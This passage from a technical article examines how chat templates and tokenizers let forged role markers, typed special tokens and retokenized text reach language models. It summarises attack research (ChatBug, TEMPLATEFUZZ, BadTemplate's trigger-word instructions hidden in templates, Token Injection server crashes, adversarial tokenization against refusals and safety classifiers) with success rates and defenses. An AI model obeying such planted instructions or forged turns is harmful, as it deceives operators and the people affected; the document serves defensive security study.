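None of this changes the survival rates, which don't depend on a model, sampling or any assumption about roles. They show that when a developer relies on double braces, forged headings and labels reach the next stage unchanged. Whether a model then obeys them depends on the model.

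### A toolkit where HTML escaping fits

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building applications on language models, uses its own template format by default and offers Handlebars as an added option, according to Microsoft's *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024). The toolkit sends the completed template as one string only to services that continue a text. For a chat model, it first parses the string back into separate messages. The Microsoft source thus contradicts Rashidi, who presents Handlebars as the default and describes the toolkit as sending its prompts in a single user message.

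This makes HTML escaping much more useful, because the next reader is now an XML parser, which also treats angle brackets as structure. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes the danger: outside text could contain one tag that closes the user's message and another that opens a system message. With the toolkit's default settings, the hiring assistant's CV would go through three steps:

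1. The toolkit escapes the CV and inserts it between the tags of a user message.
2. The XML parser splits the string into messages. The CV no longer contains any angle brackets, so it can't close its own message or open another.
3. The toolkit converts the codes back to the original characters and sends the CV to the model as the content of a user message.

The CV stays in its place, and the model reads it as the candidate wrote it. However, the last step also restores any ChatML or Llama-3 markers that the candidate typed. Their survival rate at that point is 1.00 for every style, so the chat template and the tokenizer have to handle them.

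Semantic Kernel also accepts templates in Liquid, another templating language, where each role label ends in a colon. HTML escaping does not change colons, so outside text could contain a working label. In May 2024, the developer LittleLittleCloud (2024) fixed this in *Net*, a change to the toolkit's code that replaced every colon in the inserted text with a code and restored it after the toolkit had found the real labels. This method escapes the marker the templates actually use, and because ordinary software reads the labels, that software can restore the colons before the model sees the text.

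Even well-chosen escaping has to cover every value. Until August 2025, Semantic Kernel automatically escaped plain strings but not structured values, such as a customer record with separate fields for first and last names. Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025) explains that the toolkit now stops with an error on such values unless the developer turns off automatic escaping for them. Microsoft tells developers to escape the fields by hand before doing so.

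### Why developers turn escaping off

Escaping damages ordinary text when nothing converts the codes back. For example, a candidate called O'Brien becomes `O&#x27;Brien` in the prompt. In *Token replacement unintentionally escapes prompt as HTML markup*, codebymikey reported a similar fault in the AI agent software for Drupal, a system for managing websites. Quotation marks in an agent's instructions turned into HTML codes. The proposed fix was to insert the instructions as plain text.

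Other tools have made the same choice for prompts in general. Pydantic's *Template Reference*, the specification for a prompt management service, says the service disables HTML escaping, so double and triple braces do the same thing. The *prompt and generation guide* for elizaOS, an agent framework, says the framework automatically converts double braces to triple ones. LangChain's *How do I prevent HTML tags from being escaped in prompts* advises users to type triple braces when they need to check a model's HTML output. Handlebars' *(Pre-)Compilation* lists an option that turns off escaping for a whole template.

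These decisions are reasonable, since the codes make prompts harder to read and protect only some marker styles. But because of them, a security reviewer who finds double braces in a prompt template can't assume that anything is escaped, and must also check the settings of the software that fills in the template.

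## Chat templates that differ from the one used in training

Developers use conversations in one format to train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The software that serves the model has to reproduce that format, and it can get small details wrong. *Tokenization Gotchas*, a note by the engineer Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, gives an example with `[INST]`, the ordinary text that marks the start of a user's message in Llama-2.

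Axolotl, a popular training framework, converts each piece of a prompt into tokens and then joins the lists of tokens. Hugging Face's chat templates join the pieces as text, and the tokenizer then converts the whole string. The results differ in one place:

| Piece | Joined as tokens | Joined as text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sequence | 1 | 1 |
| Opening bracket | 518 | 29961 |
| Four letters | 25580 | 25580 |
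| Closing bracket | 29962 | 29962 |

Token 518 is a bracket with a space before it, and token 29961 is a bracket without one. The tokenizer adds the space when it encodes the marker by itself. If a developer trains a model with Axolotl and serves it with the Hugging Face template, the marker at the start of a conversation contains a token that the model never saw in that position during training.

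Axolotl works this way because it is easier to identify the tokens in the model's replies while the pieces are still separate. Training software needs to identify them because it usually scores a model only on its own replies.

Husain's other example uses a fine-tuned Mistral model. When the software joins the pieces as text, the tokenizer drops a newline just before a marker. Husain recommends decoding the tokens right before they enter the model, which reveals the missing newline. The bracket mismatch is easier to overlook because tokens 518 and 29961 look the same when decoded one at a time, so comparing token numbers is safer. Husain doesn't measure how either mismatch affects a model's answers, and a one-space difference may well be harmless.

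### One template, several interpreters

A chat template is a program written in Jinja, a Python templating language, and model publishers ship it with the tokenizer. Much serving software isn't written in Python. *Why Jinja2 in C++?* (2026) explains that developers of such software can include a whole Python interpreter, hard-code every model's format, or write their own Jinja interpreter.

Many projects have written their own engines to parse the same chat templates. Hugging Face renders them with MiniJinja, which is written in Rust, and also maintains a JavaScript engine, *@huggingface/jinja*. The JavaScript engine inspired the C++ one in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, and *dinja* is a port of the C++ engine to the language Dart.

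llama.cpp previously used an engine called minja. Its developer, ochafik, in *minja.hpp*, lists full compatibility with Jinja as a non-goal and supports only the features that major models' templates use. The project's tests render each template on a list with Python's Jinja and require exactly the same output from minja. This is a direct check for parser differentials, but it covers only the chosen templates and conversations.

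New templates expose gaps in an engine's Jinja support. In February 2026, a fix to llama.cpp's current engine added Jinja's test for whether a value is in a list. Without it, the template for Qwen3-Coder failed and the model couldn't call tools, according to *jinja : add missing 'in' test to template engine* (loci-dev, 2026). An error like this is at least visible. An earlier change by ochafik, in *tool-call*, made llama.cpp fall back to ChatML when it couldn't parse a model's template. The server then keeps running, but the model may receive a format it wasn't trained on.

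llama.cpp also contains hard-coded C++ versions of common templates. For some models, llama.cpp's *test-chat-template.cpp* lists two different expected outputs for the same template and conversation, one for the hard-coded version and one for the Jinja engine:

| Model | Hard-coded version | Jinja engine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | no label on the system message | a label that names the system role |
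| Gemma 7B | a blank line between the system message and the user's first message | a single line break |
| FusionNet | no added spaces around the model's replies | a space on each side |
| AlphaMonarch 7B | no start token at the beginning | a start token |

The missing start token may not matter, since the tokenizer can add it later. The OpenChat difference is more serious, because the hiring assistant's system instruction would have a role label in only one version. According to a comment in the file, the hard-coded version follows a suggestion from the model's author that differs from the template the author shipped.

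Gemma's own template stops with an error if a conversation contains a system message. Both versions of the template in llama.cpp instead put the system message inside the user's first message. This follows Postel's law, which says to be liberal in what you accept. The application keeps running, but the developer's instruction now has the same role as the user's question.

Even the official template may not settle which format is right. In a discussion of llama.cpp's *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (2026), a contributor noted that Gemma 4's original templates drop the model's reasoning between tool calls, although the model's prompting guide recommends keeping it. llama.cpp added a template that keeps it. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a vLLM user reported that reasoning disappeared during tool calls with the template vLLM recommends and returned when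 they stopped using that template. Programmers can check their work against a published message format, such as OpenAI's Harmony, but for many models the template is the only specification.

llama.cpp's current engine can also record which parts of the finished string came from the user, so that the tokenizer can treat markers in those parts as ordinary text. This has a side effect, which llama.cpp documents. Some templates put a space before each message so that the tokenizer can merge it with the first word. Once the software tokenizes the template's text and the user's text separately, the space becomes a token of its own. The protection therefore creates the same kind of mismatch that Husain found between Axolotl and Hugging Face.

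### ChatBug: refusals when the format changes

A stray space probably does little harm. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether larger changes to the format could also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They hypothesized that safety training teaches a model to follow a rigid format that users don't have to follow.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted successes in two ways. The first count included every answer without a stock refusal phrase. The second included only answers that Llama Guard 2, a moderation model, judged harmful. The second count is more useful here, because a model that produces gibberish hasn't refused but hasn't helped the attacker either. When they removed every marker for Vicuna, an early open chat model, the first count was 90.6% and the second was 40.4%.

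The table shows the second count for the five models whose format they could change. In the last row the format is correct, but the attacker has written the first few words of the model's reply.

| Format | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 3.7% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| No markers | 40.4% | 55.6% | 12.7% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
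| ChatML | 37.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Vicuna's | – | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 77.7% |
| Own format, reply already begun | 89.4% | 83.8% | 36.4% | 84.2% | 51.0% |

Removing the markers weakened refusals in all five models, but replacing them with another model's markers usually had little effect. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers with another model's format than with its own. This supports only part of the hypothesis, because most of these models needed some recognizable conversation format to refuse, but not the exact one from training. Without any markers, a model probably treats a request as text to continue, which is what it learned to do before its safety training.

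Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were the exceptions. Vicuna answered 37.9% of the harmful requests formatted in ChatML, which llama.cpp fell back to, while Llama-2 answered only 3.3%. The two models share a vocabulary and so received the same tokens for the ChatML markers, which means the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

The attack in the last row worked to some extent on all eight models, including Claude 3 Opus (24.2%) and Gemini Pro (83.5%). In this attack the markers are in the right places, but they label the attacker's words as the model's own, and the model continues them.

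These attacks require control over the template or the start of the reply, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. In 2024, OpenAI's own API gave developers neither kind of control, Anthropic's let them begin the reply, and Microsoft's Azure service let them write the entire prompt for GPT-3.5. Anyone can change an open model's template, but they also have the weights and could train the refusals away. The results therefore matter more as a warning to operators, who may lose refusals that the model showed in testing if they forget to apply the template.

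Jiang and colleagues also trained Vicuna to refuse under these attacks. After 20 passes through the training data, none of the attacks succeeded more than 6.4% of the time, but Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. But in another 20-pass run that mixed in ordinary conversations, attacks that began Vicuna's reply for it succeeded at least half the time, and the score fell to 5.26. The tests also used the same types of attack as the training, so they don't show whether Vicuna would refuse in a format that was new to it.

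### Newer models and an automated search

Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the format changes on newer models in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*. With its own template, each model in the table gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the same 520 requests, except DeepSeek 7B, which did so for 11.7%.

| Model | No markers | ChatML | Vicuna's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 67.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73.1% | 12.9% | 26.7% |
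| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5% | 19.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 56.7% | 37.5% |

Leaving out the chat template's markers has become a less dependable attack, because the Gemma and Qwen models kept most of their refusals without them. It also makes the answers worse. Without its markers, Llama-3's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by about 30%, and the model often repeated meaningless phrases.

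The Qwen3 result for ChatML is puzzling because Qwen3's own template already uses ChatML's markers. The replacement must have changed something else, perhaps the empty reasoning block that Qwen3's template can insert. Shen and colleagues don't explain the result. Either a seemingly minor part of the template strongly affects refusals, or something went wrong in that test.

Their main aim was to automate the search for templates that stop a model from refusing but leave its answers useful. They ran the search on 12 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main reported attack success rate is 98.2%, with an average loss of 1.1% in accuracy on the multiple-choice test. For that figure, a request counts as successful if *any* of the model's five best templates works. The single best template averaged 90.5%.

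Both figures are probably somewhat high. The search tried 100 templates on each model, and the figures come from the best ones, scored on the same 520 requests used to find them. The automatic judge also marked 8% of the unsuccessful answers as successes in a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand. The search could change the wording of the system message as well as the markers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the format.

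Shen and colleagues couldn't change the templates of five commercial models, so they put imitations of the altered templates into the prompt. The best single template succeeded on 40% (Qwen-Plus) to 100% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) of 100 requests. The rate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, was 55%. The study doesn't include any of the strongest models of 2026.

They suggest training models on many different templates, so that refusals don't depend on one format, but they haven't tested this.

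### BadTemplate: instructions hidden in the template

So far, the person who changed the template was also the one asking the harmful questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, consider an attacker who changes a template for someone else to use. The attacker can't alter the model's weights or training data and doesn't need to. In the hiring assistant, the attack would go like this:

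1. The attacker copies a model's template and adds a sentence to it, such as an order to recommend any candidate whose CV contains a certain word.
2. The attacker publishes the template, alone or together with the unchanged model, and the operator downloads it.
3. The application sends its usual list of messages, which contains only the developer's instruction in the system role.
4. The template adds the attacker's sentence after that instruction, inside the same pair of system markers.
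5. The model treats both as the developer's words. It works normally until a CV contains the trigger word.

A log of the messages the application sent would look normal. The model also followed its system message, as it was trained to do.

People install chat templates written by strangers, partly because Jinja interpreters are incompatible with one another. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers replacements for Qwen's official templates, which it says contain Python-specific code that breaks other software. Another replacement, *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, advertises 25 fixes.

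Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five text-classification tasks. The hidden instruction told the model to give a particular label to any text containing the trigger. The table shows how often models gave that label when the trigger was a single meaningless word. The second column shows the rate for a perfectly accurate model with a clean template, which is above zero because some of the texts belonged under that label anyway.

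| Task and number of labels | Clean template | Phi-3.5 mini | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2) | 50% | 47% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam (2) | 50% | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| News topics (4) | 25% | 79% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon products (6) | 17% | 31% | 46% | 36% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 7% | 55% | 35% | 94% | 100% |

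The attack generally worked better on stronger models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those models being better at following instructions. If so, better models won't solve the problem. Gemini's template isn't public, so Wang and colleagues typed the hidden instruction into its system message. This tests whether the model obeys the instruction, but not whether anyone could plant it in a commercial service.

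On texts without the trigger, Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so an operator would have little reason to suspect anything. The change was sometimes easier to notice in other models. For example, Mistral Small's spam-detection accuracy fell from 77% to 52%.

### Scanning, pinning, signing and comparing

Hugging Face's scanners missed all the altered templates. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o check 40 of them for harmful instructions, five times each. It flagged harmful instructions in only 15 of those 200 checks, but it never flagged a clean template. A newer model might do better, but the task is hard because legitimate templates also add instructions. The template for DeepSeek Coder, which llama.cpp includes in its tests, contains an instruction to refuse politically sensitive questions, which is added if the developer hasn't supplied a system message.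 An instruction to label certain reviews as positive looks no more suspicious than that.

Other defenses check where a template came from or whether it has changed. Wang and colleagues didn't test the defenses below, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

Pinning means recording a cryptographic fingerprint of an approved template and refusing to load any template that doesn't match. This blocks later replacements but doesn't help if the approved template was already malicious. With signing, the publisher attaches a digital signature that the operator's software verifies. A valid signature shows who published the template and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is trustworthy. Both checks must also cover the template the server actually uses. vLLM, for example, lets operators supply a separate template file that overrides the one shipped with the model.

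Comparing a template's output with the official template's can reveal what the template adds. *Verification & correctness*, from the documentation for the template library chat-bricks, describes tests that render sample conversations with both templates. Some tests require identical text, and others identical token IDs. The samples include conversations with and without system messages and tools. Tests like these would catch Wang and colleagues' templates, which add the hidden instruction to every system message. But a template is a program, so an attacker could make it add the instruction only when the trigger appears, and ordinary samples would miss it.

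Comparing the source code of the two templates avoids this problem, but it also flags every legitimate fix, so someone has to read the differences. Decoding the recorded token IDs of real conversations would also expose a hidden instruction, even one that the template adds only once, because an instruction can affect the model only if its tokens are in the input.

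## Special tokens typed as ordinary text

Even the official template copies a CV into the finished string exactly as the candidate typed it. If the CV contains the characters that spell a role marker, the tokenizer's settings determine whether it encodes them as ordinary text or as the marker itself.

A tokenizer typically encodes a string in two passes. It first searches the whole string for the exact spelling of each special token in its vocabulary, cuts the string at each match, and inserts that token's reserved number. It then applies byte-pair encoding to the text between the cuts. The search compares only characters, so it matches a special token's spelling in the middle of a CV just as it matches one the template added.

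Without the search, the tokenizer applies byte-pair encoding to the marker, as it does to any other text. A harmless example is GPT-2's end-of-text marker, which separated unrelated documents in the model's training data. The table shows how tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, encodes it.

| Treatment of the marker | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| As a special token | 50256 |
| As ordinary text | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |

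A GPT-2 tokenizer can encode the string `<|endoftext|>` as the special token 50256 or as seven ordinary tokens (`<`, `|`, `end`, `of`, `text`, `|` and `>`). GPT-2 learned token 50256, but not the seven-token sequence, as the border between two documents, so it may treat the text after token 50256 as unrelated to what came before.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In the post that Willison relayed, Andrej Karpathy describes a similar test of Llama-3's tokenizer on Hugging Face's default settings. He encoded a string that contained the model's end-of-text marker. The tokenizer added a start token (128000) at the front and converted the typed marker into special token 128001. Karpathy argued that encoding functions should never look for special tokens in strings, and guessed that around half of existing code had bugs related to this.

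In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by joining a fixed command with text a user typed, such as a name. The database parses the result as one string, so a quotation mark in the name can end the name early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. Prompts have the same weakness because the tokenizer also receives one string and identifies special tokens by their spelling.

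Database programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The program sends the command and the user's values separately, and the database parses only the command. The equivalent for a language model is to encode the candidate's text separately from the markers.

However, the two remedies don't give the same protection. A database never executes a value passed as a parameter, but a model may follow an instruction in the CV even if every marker around it is ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B did so about 40% of the time in the test by Zhan and colleagues. Karpathy's comparison is accurate for the tokenizer and for any ordinary program that acts on token numbers, but not for the model.

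### What each tokenizer does by default

Three widely used tools treat a typed marker differently:

| Tool | Default | How to get ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken, `encode` | stops with an error | `disallowed_special=()`, or call `encode_ordinary` instead |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | special token | `split_special_tokens=True` |
| llama.cpp server, tokenize endpoint | special token | `parse_special` set to false |
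| llama.cpp, `llama-tokenize` command | special token | `--no-parse-special` |

tiktoken's default is the nearest to a recognizer in LangSec's sense, because it rejects the input before anything acts on it. It can also be a nuisance. An application that only wants to count the tokens in a retrieved document will stop if the document quotes a marker. The error message then suggests several remedies, and the first is to allow the marker as a special token, which is the wrong choice for untrusted text.

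Some libraries built on tiktoken encode typed special tokens as ordinary text instead. Code in PyTorch's documentation passes an empty set of allowed tokens and switches off the error, then adds the start and end token IDs separately. MaxText, a library for training language models, also encodes typed markers as ordinary text by default.

Hugging Face's library has two settings that are easy to confuse. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, `add_special_tokens` controls whether the tokenizer adds its own tokens, such as the start token, and is on by default. Turning it off doesn't change how the tokenizer treats markers already in the text. `split_special_tokens` controls that, and is off by default. When it is on, a start marker written as an "s" in angle brackets becomes three ordinary tokens. Karpathy recommends turning `add_special_tokens` off and `split_special_tokens` on, and adding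 the special tokens in code. According to the documentation, passing `split_special_tokens` also affects the tokenizer's internal state, so developers whose programs share a tokenizer between requests should check that later calls still behave as intended.

llama.cpp's library function takes the choice as an argument, so every programmer who calls it has to make one. Docs.rs' *Function llama_cpp_sys::llama_tokenize* lists the argument under an older name, `special`. The server's tokenize endpoint, which returns the tokens for any text sent to it, didn't offer the choice until July 2025. IsaacDynamo (2025), in *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint (#14783)*, added the option and set its default to true. The command-line tool also parses markers unless the user objects, according to Debian's manual page.

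Switching the search off can also affect text that contains no special tokens. In at least one version of llama.cpp, it changed how the tokenizer for OLMo, an open model, handled repeated spaces. The test string was "Hello world of spaces", with three spaces after "Hello" and four after "of".

| Special tokens parsed | Special tokens not parsed |
|---|---|
| 12092: "Hello" | 12092: "Hello" |
| 50275: three spaces | 245: two spaces |
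| 10186: "world" | 1533: space and "world" |
| 273: space and "of" | 273: space and "of" |
| 50274: four spaces | 341: three spaces |
| 31748: "spaces" | 8470: space and "spaces" |

OLMo's developers had added entries for runs of spaces to the vocabulary by hand, and the option that switches off the search for special tokens disabled those entries along with the real control tokens. A tokenizer can safely keep recognizing runs of spaces in a CV, because they don't give the text any authority. An operator who switches the search off should therefore compare the tokens of some ordinary documents before and after the change.

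### Encoding the pieces separately

Each of these settings applies to a whole call, so when a finished prompt is encoded, the template's markers and any that the candidate typed are treated the same way. By default, they all become special tokens. The safer setting encodes them as ordinary text, which leaves the model without any role tokens, and some models then refuse far fewer harmful requests.

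Karpathy thought that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates would also be safe, and Willison recommended it but asked for confirmation. By default, the function doesn't solve the problem, because it joins the pieces as text before the tokenizer runs.

To keep typed markers apart from real ones, the software has to tokenize before it joins. For the hiring assistant, it would do the following:

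1. Encode the developer's instruction, the recruiter's question and the CV in separate calls, without searching for special tokens.
2. Look up the reserved numbers of the role markers in the vocabulary.
3. Join the lists of numbers in the order that the template prescribes.

A candidate can now type any characters without producing a reserved number, so it is possible to prove that the sequence has only one reading.

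Mistral AI's older method of building prompts inserted the token IDs for the start and end of the sequence directly, but encoded the instruction markers as text, in the same tokenizer call as the user's message. Mistral AI now recommends control tokens for the markers. The advantages it lists include robustness against prompt injection, shorter sequences and fewer problems where two pieces of text meet.

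Chat templates make separate encoding harder because they are programs that produce text. A template can trim a message, change its case or join it to something else before the tokenizer receives it. The non-goals of Minja, the template engine that llama.cpp used previously, include addressing the "glaring" prompt injection risks in current chat templates.

llama.cpp's newer engine keeps track of the user's text with a flag on each string, which it carries through the template's operations. As llama.cpp's documentation explains, changing a string to uppercase preserves the flag. When the template appends one string to another, the engine keeps them as separate parts, each with its own flag. The output is a list of parts instead of a plain string.

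When an operation merges several strings into one part, the engine flags the result as input only if every string was flagged. A part that mixes the template's words with the candidate's therefore counts as the template's, so a marker typed in it could still become a special token. The engine also flags the message's role name as input, because it arrives with the message. This breaks role markers in templates that build them by putting the role name between brackets, so developers need to rewrite those templates before they turn the protection on.

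### Typed placeholders that crash a server

Several programs process the token numbers before the model does. *Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, showed that special tokens typed into a chat message could crash these programs. One instance of a serving program can handle requests from hundreds of users, so a crash can affect all of them.

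The crashes involved models that accept images or video. Their prompts contain placeholder tokens that mark where the image data belongs. Normally the software adds a placeholder only when a user attaches an image. If a user types the placeholder's spelling without attaching an image, the token sequence contains a placeholder with no image data to match it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), a security advisory that credits Ding and Xu, explains how this affected vLLM. Before running the model, vLLM calculates a position for every token. It counts the placeholders and looks up the dimensions of each image or video in a list. If a text-only request contains placeholders, the list is empty, so the lookup fails with an error that no other code handles. In some installations, a single such request stopped the worker process, and the server ran at reduced capacity until someone restarted it.

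The effects differed in other programs. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, the first request corrupted its internal state and a second crashed the GPU process. A single request made Ollama, a program for running models locally, try to read memory outside the permitted range and crash. Ding and colleagues also found problems in SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI, and on hosted platforms including Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA NIM. Some failures stopped the whole engine, while others affected only the user who sent the request.

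They reported the problems in July and August 2025. These were the responses they listed in the talk:

| Developer or software | Response |
|---|---|
| Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft | fixed |
| vLLM | fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI, Ollama | none |
| MLX | not a vulnerability |
| Meta | users can only deny service to themselves |

Meta's answer is reasonable if the failure really stays within one user's request, but it wouldn't apply to an engine that crashes for everyone.

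The entry for vLLM seems to have been premature. OSV lists every release from 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 as vulnerable and 0.20.0 as the first fixed version, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) dates its advisory to May 5, 2026. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-44222, GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f and PYSEC-2026-3409. The advisory rates the severity as high and says an attacker needs no authentication, but the official score is 6.5 out of 10, or medium, based on an attacker with some basic access.

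The public record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), classifies the flaw as improper validation of an array index, meaning that the program didn't check whether the item it looked up existed. This describes the crash accurately but omits the earlier mistake of turning the user's text into a placeholder. Checking the index would prevent the crash but still let typed markers become special tokens. If the user's text were encoded separately, typed placeholders would stay out of the sequence, but the program would still crash if a bug elsewhere produced one placeholder too many. A recognizer would compare the number of placeholders with the number of attachments and reject any request where they differ. A similar check would have prevented the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL.

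These cases don't depend on what the model learned, so the comparison with SQL injection holds without the earlier reservation. The damage that Ding and colleagues demonstrated in detail was to availability, though their abstract also mentions interrupting chats and polluting a conversation's context. They built a tool to look for worse flaws, such as a way to read or alter other users' conversations, but it found none. They tested the services only from outside and called for deeper research, so this result is only weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

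### Filtering or separate encoding

Ding and colleagues advise operators to sanitize special tokens, which usually means deleting them from users' text or rejecting messages that contain them. Such a filter is quick to add, but it needs a complete, current list of the special tokens for every model it protects. Besides role markers, vocabularies contain tokens for images, the ends of documents and gaps in code, as well as tokens reserved for future use. A filter that covered only role markers would have let through every placeholder in the crash cases.

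Deleting a marker can also create a new one by joining the text on either side. Deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat". The filter therefore has to repeat the search until it finds nothing, or reject the message. It also has to run after any step that changes the characters. Semantic Kernel converts HTML codes back into angle brackets just before it sends a message, so a filter that ran earlier would miss a marker written with those codes.

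Filters also damage harmless documents that quote a marker. Karpathy noticed that ChatGPT couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker when asked, and suspected that the service was deleting it. When a service deletes a marker this way, the user doesn't know that the model received a different message from the one on the screen.

Separate encoding avoids these problems. It needs no list of forbidden spellings, and the model receives every character the candidate typed. But it is hard to adopt because existing software relies on finding markers in strings. According to Ding and colleagues, Hugging Face's library already includes a protection, but almost no open model enables it, and serving programs fail to start when it is on. If they mean `split_special_tokens`, this is unsurprising, because that setting also prevents software from finding its own markers.

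Neither defense fully restores the instruction boundary. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that hosted services running open-weight models accepted special tokens from users, who could use them to bypass the models' safeguards. Removing those tokens helped less than expected because some ordinary text can affect a model in a similar way.

That finding also applies to separate encoding, which controls who can produce the reserved numbers but not how the model responds to the rest of its vocabulary. In one respect, separate encoding protects less than deletion, because the model still receives the marker's spelling as ordinary text and may react to it, just as it may react to forged turns in a tool's results. An operator can reduce this risk by encoding user text separately and flagging for review any documents that contain marker spellings. A mistake in the list of spellings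 would then matter much less, because separate encoding would also prevent a typed marker from becoming a real one.

Developers who use a model through another company's API usually send messages as text, so only the provider can encode the pieces separately. But they can often find out how the provider handles markers by sending a message with and without a harmless one and comparing the billed token counts. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the end-of-text marker would add one token if the server parsed it as a special token, about seven if the server treated it as ordinary text, and none if the server deleted it.

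## One text, many token sequences

A CV with no markers in it can still reach a model as many different token sequences. Each token has one spelling, so a token sequence decodes to exactly one text, but most texts have other tokenizations besides the canonical one.

### Counting the possibilities

If *V* is the vocabulary, the set of valid tokenizations of a text *x* is

*T*(*x*) = { (*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) : every *t*ᵢ is in *V*, and *t*₁*t*₂…*t*ₖ = *x* }

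In other words, it contains every list of tokens whose spellings join up to give *x*. Take a vocabulary with only three entries: a, b and ab. The text abab then has four valid tokenizations:

| Tokenization | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| ab, ab | 2 |
| ab, a, b | 3 |
| a, b, ab | 3 |
| a, b, a, b | 4 |

If a vocabulary contains only the tokens a, b and ab, the text ab has two tokenizations: the single token ab, or a followed by b. A byte-pair tokenizer that has learned to merge a and b always produces the single token. When a text repeats ab *n* times, each copy can independently stay whole or split, so the text has 2ⁿ tokenizations. Twenty copies make a 40-character text with more than a million tokenizations.

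### How well models read unusual tokenizations

Models are trained almost entirely on canonical sequences, so they might be expected to fail on others. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, giving each model the questions in canonical form, in a randomly chosen finer tokenization, and with one token per character. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model kept.

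| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are impressive but somewhat overstate how well the models perform, because more than half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can keep part of its score by guessing. On one set of difficult science questions, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into character tokens. That counts as keeping 42% of the score, although guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

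An unusual tokenization can even help. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as in 1,000,000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Retokenization can also repair some glitch tokens, which make a model behave strangely.

The ability to answer such input fluently comes from instruction tuning. Without it, models given character tokens replied in garbled words such as "haviin" and "hoome", though they sometimes showed that they had understood the question. Two small tests on Llama-3.1 8B suggest that this is because the model can read words in unusual tokens but struggles to tell them from misspellings. The base model could repeat a word from its unusual tokens 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. But both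 were close to the 50% expected from guessing (48.2% for the base model and 55.8% for the tuned one) when they had to pick out a real misspelling from a pair that also contained a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognize the words but process them as misspelled. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to write clean answers to messy questions. This is a mild parser differential, because the model processes the text as full of errors while every other program that handles it reads it as correctly spelled.

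### Unchanged text, weaker refusals

A model that understands a retokenized request doesn't necessarily refuse it. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) kept the text of harmful requests the same and searched for tokenizations that made three small models more likely to comply. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer fulfills a harmful request. The table shows the average scores on three sets of requests, first for the canonical tokenization, then for the adversarial one.

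| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

For comparison, they ran three known attacks that do change the text. GCG appends an optimized string to the request, AutoDAN adds text before and after it, and FFA puts it in a deceptive template. Retokenization beat all three on Llama-3, but on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 at least one of them beat retokenization on each set. Retokenization can also be combined with these attacks. On OLMo 2, retokenizing the request inside the AutoDAN prompt raised AutoDAN's AdvBench score from 0.239 to 0.670.

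The second case study tested the same tokenizations on two safety models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard let through 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% in adversarial form. ShieldGemma let through 53.3% and 63.3%, so its failures on canonical input are a bigger problem than tokenization. Both tests assume that the classifier receives the attacker's tokens. A filter that receives text produces its own canonical tokens, so it should catch these requests as often as it catches the canonical versions.

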